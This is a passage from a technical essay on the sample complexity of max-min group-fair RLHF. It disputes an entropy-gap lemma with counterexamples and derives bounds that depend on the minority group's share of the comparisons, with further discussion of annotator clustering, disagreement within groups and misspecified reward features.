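For small errors, both terms are close to the average of $X$ and nearly cancel, leaving about half the variance of $X$. Mukherjee and colleagues lose this cancellation because they bound the terms separately and add the bounds. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, preserves the cancellation and shows that the divergence is at most $m^2/2$ if $|X|$ is at most $m$ for every response. The required number of comparisons then grows as $1/s^2$, and the factor at a gap of 0.5 drops to about 2,200. But this bound must use the coverage norm of the worst-covered response instead of an average.

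In the example, these changes would reduce the number of comparisons needed from a quadrillion to about two billion. They also replace the fourth power of the gap with a square, up to logarithms. So even if identifying the worst-off group amounted to ranking entropies, the $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ rate would not measure how hard the ranking is.

#### Full-length text

A thousand possible responses is a tiny number for a language model. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each token adds 10.8 to $\log|\mathcal Y|$. If the entropy gap stays at 0.5, the gap factor grows as follows:

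| Length of response | $\log\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert$ | Gap factor $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 108 | $1.7\times10^{14}$ |
| 100 tokens | 1,082 | $4.7\times10^{18}$ |
| 500 tokens | 5,412 | $5.4\times10^{21}$ |

The gap may grow with length, because entropies can differ more in longer texts. If it grows by 0.1 per token, $F$ levels off at about 6.5 trillion, because $F$ depends on the gap only through the gap's ratio to $\ell$.

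With a uniform reference policy, the entropy gap is bounded. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, a Gibbs policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, so its entropy is within $2/\beta$ of the maximum. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap can't exceed 20, whereas the large-gap regime for 100-token responses starts at 798. Even a gap of 20 gives a factor of 260 billion.

A newer continuity inequality helps little when responses are long. *Continuity of entropies via integral representations* (2024) proves that, for small enough $T$, the entropy of one distribution can exceed that of a second by at most $T\log(|\mathcal Y|\,p_{\max}-1)+h(T)$, where $p_{\max}$ is the second distribution's largest probability. With 1,000 responses and $p_{\max}=0.01$, the logarithm falls from 6.9 to 2.2. But even if the most likely 100-token response has a probability of only $e^{-50}$, the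 logarithm falls only from 1,082 to 1,032, because nearly all possible token strings are gibberish that the model would almost never produce.

### Does the worst-off group have the highest entropy?

All these numbers assume the entropy lemma, and the lemma is false. For a single prompt, the value of a policy to group $u$ can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_u - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_u), \qquad Z_u = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_u(y)/\beta}.$$

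The fast rates for uniform RLHF come from this identity, and $\beta\log Z_u$ is the value that group $u$ gets from its own best policy. With several prompts, both terms on the right become averages. The worst-off group is the one with the smallest right side.

The proof drops $\beta\log Z_u$, which depends on the group. This erases the difference between a group that can expect a high reward and one that can't. With a single group, dropping the term would be harmless because it doesn't depend on the policy.

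That leaves the group with the largest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_u)$, or equivalently the largest cross-entropy $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\nu_u(y)$. The cross-entropy is high if the max-min policy often gives responses that group $u$'s Gibbs policy rarely gives. The proof then replaces $\pi$ with $\nu_u$ in this sum, which turns the cross-entropy into the entropy of $\nu_u$, a quantity that does not depend on the max-min policy.

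#### A group that is always worse off

Two small examples show that each step can give the wrong group. Both have two responses (A and B), a uniform reference policy, and $\beta=1$. In the first, group 1 values both responses at 0, and group 2 values A at $-1$ and B at $-4$.

Group 2 is worse off under every possible policy. The max-min policy is therefore group 2's own Gibbs policy, which answers A 95% of the time and has an entropy of 0.19. Group 1 is indifferent, so its Gibbs policy picks each answer half the time and has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy lemma selects group 1 as the worst-off group, even though group 2 is worse off.

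More data makes the error more certain, because the entropy gap is 0.50 and ranking the estimated entropies always gives the wrong group once each estimate is accurate to within 0.25.

The example fits the linear class that Mukherjee and colleagues assume, using a single feature with a value of 1 for A and 4 for B, and parameters $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=-1$. Comparisons then determine both parameters, so the lemma fails even where the linear class removes the zero-point problem. Without the linear restriction, adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards makes group 1 the worse-off group under every policy but doesn't change either Gibbs policy, so no rule based only on the Gibbs policies can identify the worse-off group in both cases.

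#### Groups that tie

One possible repair to the lemma is to normalise the rewards so that $Z_u=1$ for every group, which makes it valid to drop $\log Z_u$. In the second example, group 1's Gibbs policy is $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and group 2's is $(0.4,\,0.6)$. The normalised rewards are $(0.59,\,-1.61)$ for group 1 and $(-0.22,\,0.18)$ for group 2.

The max-min policy answers A about 69% of the time. Both groups then have the same expected reward, about $-0.10$, so neither is uniquely worst-off. Raising the frequency of A would hurt group 2, while lowering it would hurt group 1. Yet the entropies are 0.33 and 0.67, so the lemma identifies group 2 as the worst-off, and the theorem uses a gap of 0.35, well above zero.

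At least two groups must tie for worst-off in this way whenever all $Z_u$ are equal and the groups' Gibbs policies $\nu_u$ differ. With equal $Z_u$, the max-min policy minimises the largest of the divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_u)$. If one group were strictly worst-off, the max-min policy would be the best policy for that group alone, $\nu_u$. But the group's divergence from that policy is zero, the smallest possible, which would make it the best-off group. The theorem requires a single worst-off group, which exists only if the $Z_u$ differ, yet its proof drops the $Z_u$ terms.

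Ties are also common without this normalisation. In the earlier example with four responses and $\beta=0.1$, both groups receive an expected reward of about 1.96 under the max-min policy. The groups' Gibbs policies have entropies of 0.0005 and 0.093, and the lemma again selects group 2.

#### When the lemma holds

The identity gives an exact test for a single worst-off group. Group $u$ is strictly worst-off under the max-min policy if and only if, for every other group $v$,

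$$\log Z_v - \log Z_u > \mathrm{KL}(\nu_u\,\|\,\nu_v).$$

In words, group $v$'s value under its own best policy must exceed group $u$'s value under its own best policy by more than group $v$ loses when the policy suits group $u$. In the example where group 2 is always worse off, the left side is 1.64 and the right side is 0.50. The entropy lemma is correct if a group that meets this condition also happens to have the highest entropy.

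This does happen in one natural case, when the reference policy is uniform and all groups rank the responses alike but care to different degrees, so that $r_u = c_u\,r$ with a common nonnegative reward $r$. The group with the smallest $c_u$ then gets the lowest reward from any policy. It also has the flattest preferences, so its Gibbs policy has the highest entropy.

However, the lemma can select the wrong group. If $r$ is never positive, so that groups measure how far a response falls short of ideal, the group with the largest $c_u$ is worst-off and has the lowest entropy, so the lemma selects the best-off group. The lemma can also select the wrong group when the reference policy isn't uniform. If the reference answers A 99% of the time and only B has a positive reward, a group that cares more about B has a more even Gibbs policy, at least until B becomes the more likely answer. The group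 that cares least is still worst-off, but its entropy can now be the lowest.

The entropy gap is also a poor measure of difficulty when it is zero. With a uniform reference policy, the two parties that value three alternatives at 1, ½ and 0 and at 0, ½ and 1 have mirror-image Gibbs policies with equal entropies, so $\Delta_{\min}=0$ and $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ is infinite. But finitely many samples are enough to estimate each party's three rewards to within a small error, and those estimates are enough to find a policy that is nearly fair to both.

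### What remains of the price

The false lemma affects the proof but not the algorithm, because SharedRep-RLHF never computes an entropy. It maximises the lowest estimated reward directly, so in the example where group 2 is always worse off, good reward estimates would lead it to the right policy. The proof has another gap, because the entropy lemma describes a policy trained without the pessimism penalty, while the algorithm trains its policy with one.

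The algorithm can find a good policy without identifying the worst-off group. If two groups' expected rewards differ by 0.01, confusing them changes the minimum by only 0.01. Nearly tied groups are the hardest to tell apart, but confusing them also does the least harm. A bound can therefore control the error in the minimum without a term for the gap between groups.

Such a bound must still account for small groups. The theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues does not include $N_u$ because it relies on their concentration lemma. Two datasets with a million comparisons each and the same $\Sigma$ therefore get the same guarantee, even if the minority supplied 200,000 comparisons in one and a single comparison in the other. If each group's estimate improves only with its own comparisons, the requirement on $N$ becomes a requirement on $N_u$, so the required total is 100 times larger for a group that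 supplies 1% of the comparisons.

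## A bound set by the minority's share of the data

We can bound the loss of a max-min policy without identifying the worst-off group, because the minimum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any of them. If every group's estimated value is within 0.05 of the truth, so is the estimated minimum. Applying standard steps from the theory of uniform RLHF to each group then gives a short proof of a sample bound without an entropy gap.

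### The derivation

Suppose the developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. Let $V_u(\pi)$ be the expected reward of group $u$ under policy $\pi$, measured from a zero point the developer has fixed, and let $\hat V_u(\pi)$ be its estimate.

1. Apply the single-reward error bound to each group with $\delta/U$ in place of $\delta$. The chance that it fails for any of the $U$ groups is then at most $\delta$. If it holds for all of them, every group and every policy satisfies
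$$|\hat V_u(\pi) - V_u(\pi)| \le b_u(\pi), \qquad b_u(\pi) = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(U/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u}}\;\kappa_u(\pi).$$
Here $c$ is a universal constant, and $\kappa_u(\pi)$ is now the coverage norm of the policy's average features under group $u$'s comparisons alone.
2. Define the pessimistic value $L_u(\pi) = \hat V_u(\pi) - b_u(\pi)$. It is never above $V_u(\pi)$ and at most $2b_u(\pi)$ below it. Choose the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat J(\pi) = \min_u L_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
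3. Split the loss against the best max-min policy $\pi^\star$, where $J$ is the true max-min objective:
$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$
The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$, and the last is at most zero because $L_u\le V_u$.
4. In the remaining bracket the KL penalties cancel, since both belong to $\pi^\star$. Let $v$ be the group with the lowest pessimistic value under $\pi^\star$. Then
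$$\min_u V_u(\pi^\star) - L_v(\pi^\star) \;\le\; V_v(\pi^\star)-L_v(\pi^\star) \;\le\; 2\,b_v(\pi^\star).$$

The loss is therefore at most $2\max_u b_u(\pi^\star)$. It stays below $\varepsilon$ if every group has

$$N_u \;\ge\; \frac{4c^2\,\big(d+\log(U/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\;\kappa_u(\pi^\star)^2.$$

The number of groups $U$ enters the bound only through a logarithm. With $d=100$ features and $\delta=0.05$, going from 2 groups to 1,000 raises $d+\log(U/\delta)$ from 103.7 to 109.9.

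Step 4 works for any $v$, so the bound holds even when groups tie, and it needs no counterpart to the $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ of Mukherjee and colleagues.

The bound in step 4 can also be tightened. If group $u$'s value under $\pi^\star$ exceeds the minimum by a margin $m_u$, the same line shows that the loss is at most $\max_u\,(2b_u(\pi^\star)-m_u)$, or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example of experts and beginners, the beginners' margin is 2, so for $\varepsilon=0.1$ they can have an error bar of 1.05, while the experts need one of 0.05. The beginners therefore need about 1/440 as many comparisons, other things being equal.

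#### No group below the reference

Linearity matters only in step 1. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) handles more general rewards, such as neural networks, by keeping every reward model whose likelihood is close to the maximum and scoring a policy by the worst of them. Doing this separately for each group gives another valid $L_u$.

Zhan and colleagues also subtract the value of a reference distribution, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If that distribution produced the data, their policy is at least as good as the data. The same argument applies to groups if we measure each group's value as its gain over the reference policy. The reference policy's gain and error bar are then both zero for every group, so $\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})=0$. The learned policy scores at least as high, and since $L_u\le V_u$,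 no group is worse off than under the reference policy.

This protection can disadvantage everyone else. If a group has supplied very few comparisons, the data are consistent with nearly any change of policy hurting it. The pessimistic learner then stays close to the reference policy, and the other groups forgo improvements that might not have hurt the small group.

### The published version

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for rewards built from $K$ common directions. Up to a constant, the loss of their egalitarian policy is at most their 2026 error bound for a party's reward times the largest coverage norm of the best policy under any party's data. They split the loss into the same three brackets, but for the minimum they prove a slightly more general lemma. If we change the numbers in a sorted list and sort it again, the entry in any given position changes by at most the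 largest change in any single number. The same guarantee would therefore hold for a policy that maximises the value of the second-worst-off party, or of the median one.

The theorem holds under the same conditions as their reward estimate. It also has no KL penalty and allows only deterministic policies, and the latter is a restriction under max-min. If one response is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, and another response is worth the reverse, only choosing between them with equal probability gives both parties ½. Any deterministic policy gives one party 0, so a policy with a max-min value of 0 has no loss when measured against the best deterministic policy.

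The derivation above also covers randomised policies, provided the learner searches the set that contains $\pi^\star$. Zhong and colleagues expect a KL penalty to add a further KL term to the bound, but step 4 doesn't need one.

### How much more than uniform RLHF?

The uniform bound comes from the same argument with one group, so the constants cancel in the ratio. Apart from the small change in the logarithm, separate reward models need

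$$\frac{N_{\text{fair}}}{N_{\text{uniform}}} \;\approx\; \max_u\;\frac{1}{s_u}\cdot\frac{\kappa_u^2}{\kappa^2}$$

times as many comparisons, where $s_u=N_u/N$ is group $u$'s share. If coverage is equally good everywhere, the ratio is one over the smallest share. If the smallest group's coverage norm is twice the uniform one, the ratio is four times that.

In the running example with 100 features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $LB=1$, uniform RLHF needs about 270,000 comparisons, while group-fair RLHF needs about 270,000 from each group. If a minority supplies 1% of the data, the total rises to about 27 million. A developer who can choose whom to ask could instead collect equal numbers from each group. This multiplies the uniform count by $U$, giving about 540,000 comparisons for two groups.

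| Groups | Smallest share | Total with fixed shares | Total with equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.35 million | 540,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 27 million | 540,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 27 million | 5.4 million |
| 100 | 1% | 27 million | 27 million |

The table omits the logarithm of $U$, which adds at most 5% here. Using the $\gamma$ that the proof supports multiplies every total by 3.5 but leaves the ratios unchanged.

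A quota reduces the number of labels a developer has to collect, but not the number of people it has to contact. If each annotator makes 100 comparisons, 270,000 minority comparisons require 2,700 minority annotators. If the minority is 1% of the population, the developer has to contact about 270,000 people to find them, the same number as under fixed shares. With a quota, most of those people don't have to label anything, so it is worthwhile if finding out someone's group costs much less than 100 comparisons.

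Giving the minority's comparisons more weight in the loss cannot replace a quota, because it does not give the group any more data. With separate models, multiplying a group's loss by 99 does not change its minimiser.

The ratio can also be far smaller than one over the smallest share. Suppose the experts supply 90% of the data and the beginners 10%. With the same coverage and the same $\gamma$, the experts need 270,000 comparisons and the beginners, because of their margin, need about 600. A total of 300,000 is enough, which is only 1.1 times the uniform count. A small group greatly increases the total needed when it is also close to being worst-off.

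### What a shared representation can save

The minority discussed earlier has 1% of the data, and its reward is the average of three large groups' rewards. If the developer freezes the large groups' reward models and fits only three coefficients for the minority, the total number of comparisons needed in the running example falls from 27 million to about 4.6 million, including 46,000 from the minority. If the large groups' rewards were known exactly, about 15,500 minority comparisons would be enough.

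The egalitarian bound of Zhong and colleagues gives a saving of similar size when there are many groups. For 100 equal-sized groups with two common directions, and with the unknown constants again set to 1, the total drops from about 28 million samples to 7.8 million, which is still 29 times the uniform count.

Sharing saves nothing with two groups and two directions, or for a taste that no other group has.

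### Why the minority has to be asked

A small example shows that no method can do without the minority's comparisons. An upper bound containing $1/N_u$ doesn't prove this, since a better method might not need them.

There is one prompt with two responses, A and B, and no KL penalty. The majority values each response at 1. The minority values one at $\Delta$ and the other at $-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. The learner doesn't know which response the minority prefers, but it knows everything else, including $\Delta$ and the fact that the minority is worst-off under every policy.

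The best policy always gives the minority's preferred response and has value $\Delta$. A policy that gives this response half the time or less has value at most zero, so its loss relative to the best policy is at least $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is slightly above $\varepsilon$, a learner that guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ must give the preferred response more than half the time, so the minority's preference can be read from its policy.

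The majority's labels are coin flips whichever response that is. A minority annotator chooses the preferred response with probability $\sigma(2\Delta)$, which is 55% for $\Delta=0.1$. The KL divergence between the two possible distributions of a minority label is at most $2\Delta^2$. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, a standard limit on how reliably any test can tell two distributions apart, then requires

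$$N_u \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1/4\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this is 80 minority comparisons at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 8,000 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. With a 1% share, the totals are 8,000 and 800,000.

Knowing the worst-off group from the start didn't help the learner here, and a shared representation wouldn't have helped either. Suppose one known trait favours A and another favours B, and the minority's weight on the A trait is either slightly above or slightly below a half. The learner still has to answer the same question from the same labels.

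#### Features and coverage

The example has a single unknown, so it can't show how the number of samples needed grows with $d$. The minimax lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for a single reward does show this, because its proof in effect combines $d/3$ such problems, one per prompt. Each prompt has a fallback response and two good candidates, one of which is slightly better or slightly worse than the other. Annotators compare that candidate with the fallback in only a fraction $2/\kappa^2$ of cases. More prompts leave fewer comparisons for each, which gives the factor $d$, and the rarity of the useful comparisons gives the factor $\kappa^2$.

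Now let the minority have this problem, and let the majority value every response equally and highly. The max-min value is then the minority's value, and the majority's labels are again coin flips. Any method that solves the group-fair problem also solves the single-reward problem with $N_u$ comparisons. In the worst case, for more than six features and $\kappa\ge2$, the total must therefore be at least of order

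$$\frac{d\,\kappa^2}{s_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest share. The bound for separate models matches this apart from $1/\gamma^2$ and the logarithms, so the factor $1/s_{\min}$ is not an artefact of the derivation.

Zhong and colleagues also state a lower bound for many parties. With $n$ comparisons from each party, the loss under the Nash objective is at least of order $\kappa\sqrt{K/n}$. This bound doesn't show that imbalance increases the loss, because in the proof all parties have the same reward and identical datasets, down to the labels, so the learner gets only $n$ distinct comparisons however many parties there are.

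For rewards that need not be linear, Zhan and colleagues prove that poor coverage raises the worst-case loss whatever the method. If the best policy may give some response up to $C$ times as often as it appears in the data, this loss is of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ once $N$ is large. In the construction with a contented majority, $N$ becomes $N_u$. The ratio $C$ applies to whole responses, so small differences per token multiply. A policy that is 1.1 times as likely as the data to produce each of 100 tokens has a ratio of about 14,000. Zhan and colleagues show that bounding only the per-token ratio is not enough to make learning possible in general.

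These limits also apply without a reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case rate, which again depends on coverage and dimension, for every method that learns only from comparisons of the base policy's responses, including direct preference optimisation.

#### When pooling costs more

The ratio $1/s_{\min}$ compares two methods that usually have different target policies. In the example with the contented majority, the target is the same. The majority's coin flips cancel out on average, so the pooled labels slightly favour the minority's preferred response, and uniform RLHF eventually finds it. But when the minority has a 1% share, the pooled preference is a hundred times weaker than the minority's. Because uniform RLHF ignores group labels, it needs at least 800,000 comparisons to detect this preference at $\varepsilon=0.1$,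 a hundred times the 8,000 that could conceivably be enough for a learner given the labels.

#### Conflict and the KL penalty

The contented-majority problem gets easier with a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy. Staying at the reference policy loses only about $\Delta^2/2\beta$, so a small preference hardly matters. This effect explains the $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ rate that Zhao and colleagues proved for a single reward with fresh comparisons.

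The effect disappears when groups prefer opposite responses. Suppose group 1 values A at 1, group 2 values B at 1, and each values the other response at 0 by convention. With a uniform reference policy, the best policy chooses each response half the time, which is worth ½ to both groups. If the learner estimates group 2's reward for B as 1.1, it chooses A 52.4% of the time to equalize the estimated values. Group 2 then gets 0.476, a loss of about a quarter of the estimation error. An error one-tenth the size causes about one-tenth of the loss, whereas under uniform RLHF it would cause about a hundredth.

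Any method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons from group 2 for any moderate $\beta$, because a learner that can't tell whether B is worth 1 or $1+\Delta$ to group 2 must lose about $\Delta/8$ in at least one of the two cases. If uniform RLHF reaches the faster rate, the ratio for such groups rises by a further factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$, which is ten for $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

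### A cheaper guarantee for a different problem

In classification, protecting the worst-off group can take far fewer examples. Multi-distribution learning looks for one hypothesis, such as a classifier, that does nearly as well as possible on the worst of $k$ data distributions. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) links this problem to minimax group fairness. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) solves it with about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of hypotheses is. This matches the best-known lower bound. With $d=100$, 20 groups and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 12,000 examples. The corresponding count for separate reward models with equal quotas, $dU/\varepsilon^2$, is 200,000 even without the factor $1/\gamma^2$. Classification needs fewer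 because all groups share one hypothesis and any hypothesis can be checked against each labelled example. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples from a group are enough to check one candidate, and the examples needed to search the class are split among the groups. Group-fair RLHF also trains one policy, but each group has a reward with $d$ unknowns of its own, and a comparison of two responses doesn't directly show what the group thinks of a third one that the policy might give.

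The $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ count also requires a learner that chooses which group to sample next as it goes, while a fixed preference dataset allows only one round. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows how extra rounds reduce the number of samples needed. If one hypothesis fits every group perfectly, the optimal number of samples with $r$ rounds is about $dk^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$, so the extra samples needed to handle many groups fall quickly as rounds are added. Without a perfect hypothesis, the paper's algorithm comes close to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ in about $\sqrt k$ rounds. RLHF developers who can go back to their annotators could use rounds in a similar way. A small pilot with equal quotas would show that the beginners are far better off than the experts, and nearly all the remaining comparisons could then come from experts.

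## What the bounds assume about annotators and reward models

Counting the minority's comparisons requires knowing which ones came from the minority. Mukherjee and colleagues take the division of annotators into groups as given, and Zhong and colleagues observe which party made each comparison. Latham and Moharrami, whose bounds are for the protected minimum, call the group whose reward the policy maximises the target population. They make the stronger assumption that the target population and the protected group both label every pair in the dataset, so the protected group never has fewer labels than the target population. Applying their bounds to a minority therefore means replacing $N$ with $N_u$ in that group's error.

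### Finding groups from the labels

For datasets without group labels, Mukherjee and colleagues refer to the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF, which puts each annotator in the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. This step makes mistakes even if the reward models are perfect. Suppose that on every pair the majority prefers one response 73% of the time, and the minority prefers the other 73% of the time. With 21 comparisons per annotator, the clustering misplaces 1.1% of annotators. If the minority is 1% of all annotators, 54% of the people placed in the minority cluster belong to the majority.

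Collecting more comparisons from each annotator lowers that percentage, but recruiting more annotators doesn't. With 100 comparisons each, the clustering misplaces fewer than one annotator in 100,000. But pairs on which the groups agree don't help to sort annotators, so if the groups disagree on only one pair in ten, each annotator has to label about ten times as many pairs.

If each annotator labels only one pair, clustering annotators by preference can be impossible. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this for linear rewards in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the annotators have reward parameter $\theta$ and the other half have $-\theta$. If the two responses in a pair differ in reward by $t$ under $\theta$, the two halves choose the first response with probabilities $\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(-t)$. These average to ½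 for every pair, so the labels have the same distribution as if every annotator were indifferent.

The problem also arises with uneven splits. Since negating $t$ negates $\sigma(t)-\tfrac12$, pooled labels depend only on how much more common each $\theta$ is than its opposite. If 60% of annotators have $\theta$ and 40% have $-\theta$, the labels have the same distribution as if 20% had $\theta$ and 80% were indifferent. A policy that suits the $\theta$ group harms 40% of people in the first population but nobody in the second.

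Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick the best of three responses. They rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that, with unlimited people, such choices determine the whole distribution of $\theta$. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that the responses a person sees don't depend on their $\theta$, and that very large values of $\theta$ are rare enough.

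The middle response distinguishes the two populations. Suppose three responses are worth 1, 0 and −1 under $\theta$. People with $\theta$ and people with $-\theta$ both choose the middle one 24% of the time, while indifferent people choose it 33% of the time. The 60/40 population therefore chooses it 24% of the time and the 20/80 population 32%.

The theorem doesn't give the number of people this takes. Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on simulated users who each had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. Their clustering method predicted the preferences of those two with 51.5% and 55% accuracy from two-way choices, and 58% for both from three-way choices. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices recovered only a small part of the improvement the labels provide.

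Three-way choices are unnecessary if each annotator labels several pairs. In the half-and-half population, two independent labels from the same person on the same pair agree 61% of the time if that person chooses one option 73% of the time, and 50% of the time if the person is indifferent. Keeping anonymous annotator IDs may be the cheapest way for a developer to find groups.

### Disagreement inside a group

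The theorems assume that each group has a single reward function, but members of a group also disagree with each other. Fitting one reward model to a group ignores those disagreements, which is the same flaw uniform RLHF has across the whole population.

Suppose 80% of a group prefers A to B by 1, and the other 20% prefers B to A by 5. On average, B is better for the group by 0.2. But the group's pooled labels favour A 59% of the time, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.35. More comparisons make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general result that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little.

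Splitting the group helps if the disagreement is lasting, but not if it is noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous labels aren't enough to distinguish the two. If the labels on a pair split evenly, every annotator may be unsure, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may have wanted to abstain and flipped a coin.

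Repeat labels can show whether the disagreement is lasting. With each label coded as +1 or −1, let $\tau$ be the variance between annotators in their average label. The probability that two different annotators disagree is then exactly $\tau/2$ higher than the probability that one annotator's repeated labels disagree. This assumes that an annotator's repeated labels are independent given their taste. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, noise will look like lasting disagreement.

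To guarantee a correct decision with 95% confidence on whether $\tau$ is above a threshold at least 0.1 away from it, the bound of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeat pairs and 61,000 single labels, all on one pair of responses. In practice, one would average $\tau$ over many pairs of responses. If $\tau$ is high, splitting the group in two leaves each half with fewer comparisons, which raises the total that the $1/N_u$ bound requires.

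### Preferences that go in circles

Under the Bradley-Terry model, anyone who usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. A group can violate this even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of the group ranks three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two-thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

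Zhong and colleagues also prove a second theorem that requires no reward. For each party and each pair of responses, they estimate a margin, the probability of preferring the first response minus the probability of preferring the second. They average the margins over parties with equal weights and look for a von Neumann winner, a random choice of response that no other choice beats on average. In the circular example, the winner gives each response a third of the time. To be pessimistic, their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty allowance from each margin before solving for the winner for each prompt.

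With probability at least $1-\delta$, no rival beats the resulting policy by a margin of more than

$$8\,|\mathcal Y|\,\log\!\Big(\frac{4\,U\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each party, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the pairs the winner could face. Dropping the reward requires many more comparisons because comparing two responses then gives no information about a third. With one prompt, two parties, three responses and even coverage ($C=1$), a margin of 0.1 takes about 3 million comparisons per party. With 1,000 responses it would take 2.3 trillion, even if $C$ stayed at 1.

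This guarantee isn't group-fair either. Of the two parties, one values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. Their margins cancel on every pair, so every policy is a von Neumann winner, including one that always answers A. A fair version would score each policy by the lowest margin that any group gives it against any rival. The argument used for the max-min reward would also apply to that score, but Zhong and colleagues analyse only the average.

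### Features that miss what the minority wants

A linear reward on frozen features can capture only the differences between responses that those features encode. If a language model learned its features mostly from the majority's text, it may give almost the same features to two responses that a minority reader finds very different. No $\theta$ can then separate the two responses well, however many minority annotators compare them.

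Latham and Moharrami caution that successfully fitting a linear layer on top of a feature map, even one as complex as a neural network, doesn't show that the true reward is linear in those features. If it isn't, their bounds need an extra term for the approximation error, which may not vanish with more preference data.

The size of that term follows from the proof of the single-reward error bound. Suppose the best linear reward for group $u$ is within $\zeta_u$ of the group's true reward on every response.

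1. Reward differences are then off by at most $2\zeta_u$. The logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so choice probabilities are off by at most $\zeta_u/2$.
2. Dividing by the curvature $\gamma$, as in the original proof, shows that this moves the fitted parameter by at most $\zeta_u/2\gamma$ in the norm of the compared pairs.
3. The coverage norm $\kappa_u(\pi)$ converts this shift into an error in the policy's value.

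Adding the part of the reward that the features can't express gives

$$|\hat V_u(\pi)-V_u(\pi)| \;\le\; b_u(\pi) + \zeta_u\Big(1+\frac{\kappa_u(\pi)}{2\gamma}\Big),$$

where $b_u$ is the old error bar, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. With $LB=1$, $\kappa_u=1$ and $\zeta_u=0.05$, the new term is 0.29. A pessimistic learner pays for its error bar twice, so the guaranteed loss stays at 0.58 or more. In the running example with 100 features, the noise and the shift in the fitted parameter are equally large at about 166,000 minority comparisons, and no amount of further labelling would halve the bound.

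Poor coverage amplifies the error from misfit as well as from noise, because $\kappa_u$ multiplies both. Under max-min, the group that the features describe worst can set the limit for the whole policy.

The bound on the length of $\theta$ can also fail in practice. Latham and Moharrami fitted linear rewards to frozen sentence embeddings with 768 features, scaled to length 1, and the longer of the two fitted parameter vectors had length about 116. For a vector that long, the theorem's $\gamma$ is about $10^{-101}$, and the error bound is only the trivial one, that no reward is off by more than 232.

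#### More flexible reward models

Several recent bounds use a general class of reward functions instead of a linear one. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) replaces the $d$ in the linear bound with the logarithm of a covering number. The covering number is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class. The proof still assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) study a learner that collects preferences as it goes, and prove that its total loss over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$.

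Two papers from 2026 allow the true reward to lie outside the class, though both use numerical rewards as data instead of comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives offline bounds for finite and linear classes with an explicit misspecification error. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds is of order

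$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\,D\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta} + T\zeta^2\Big],$$

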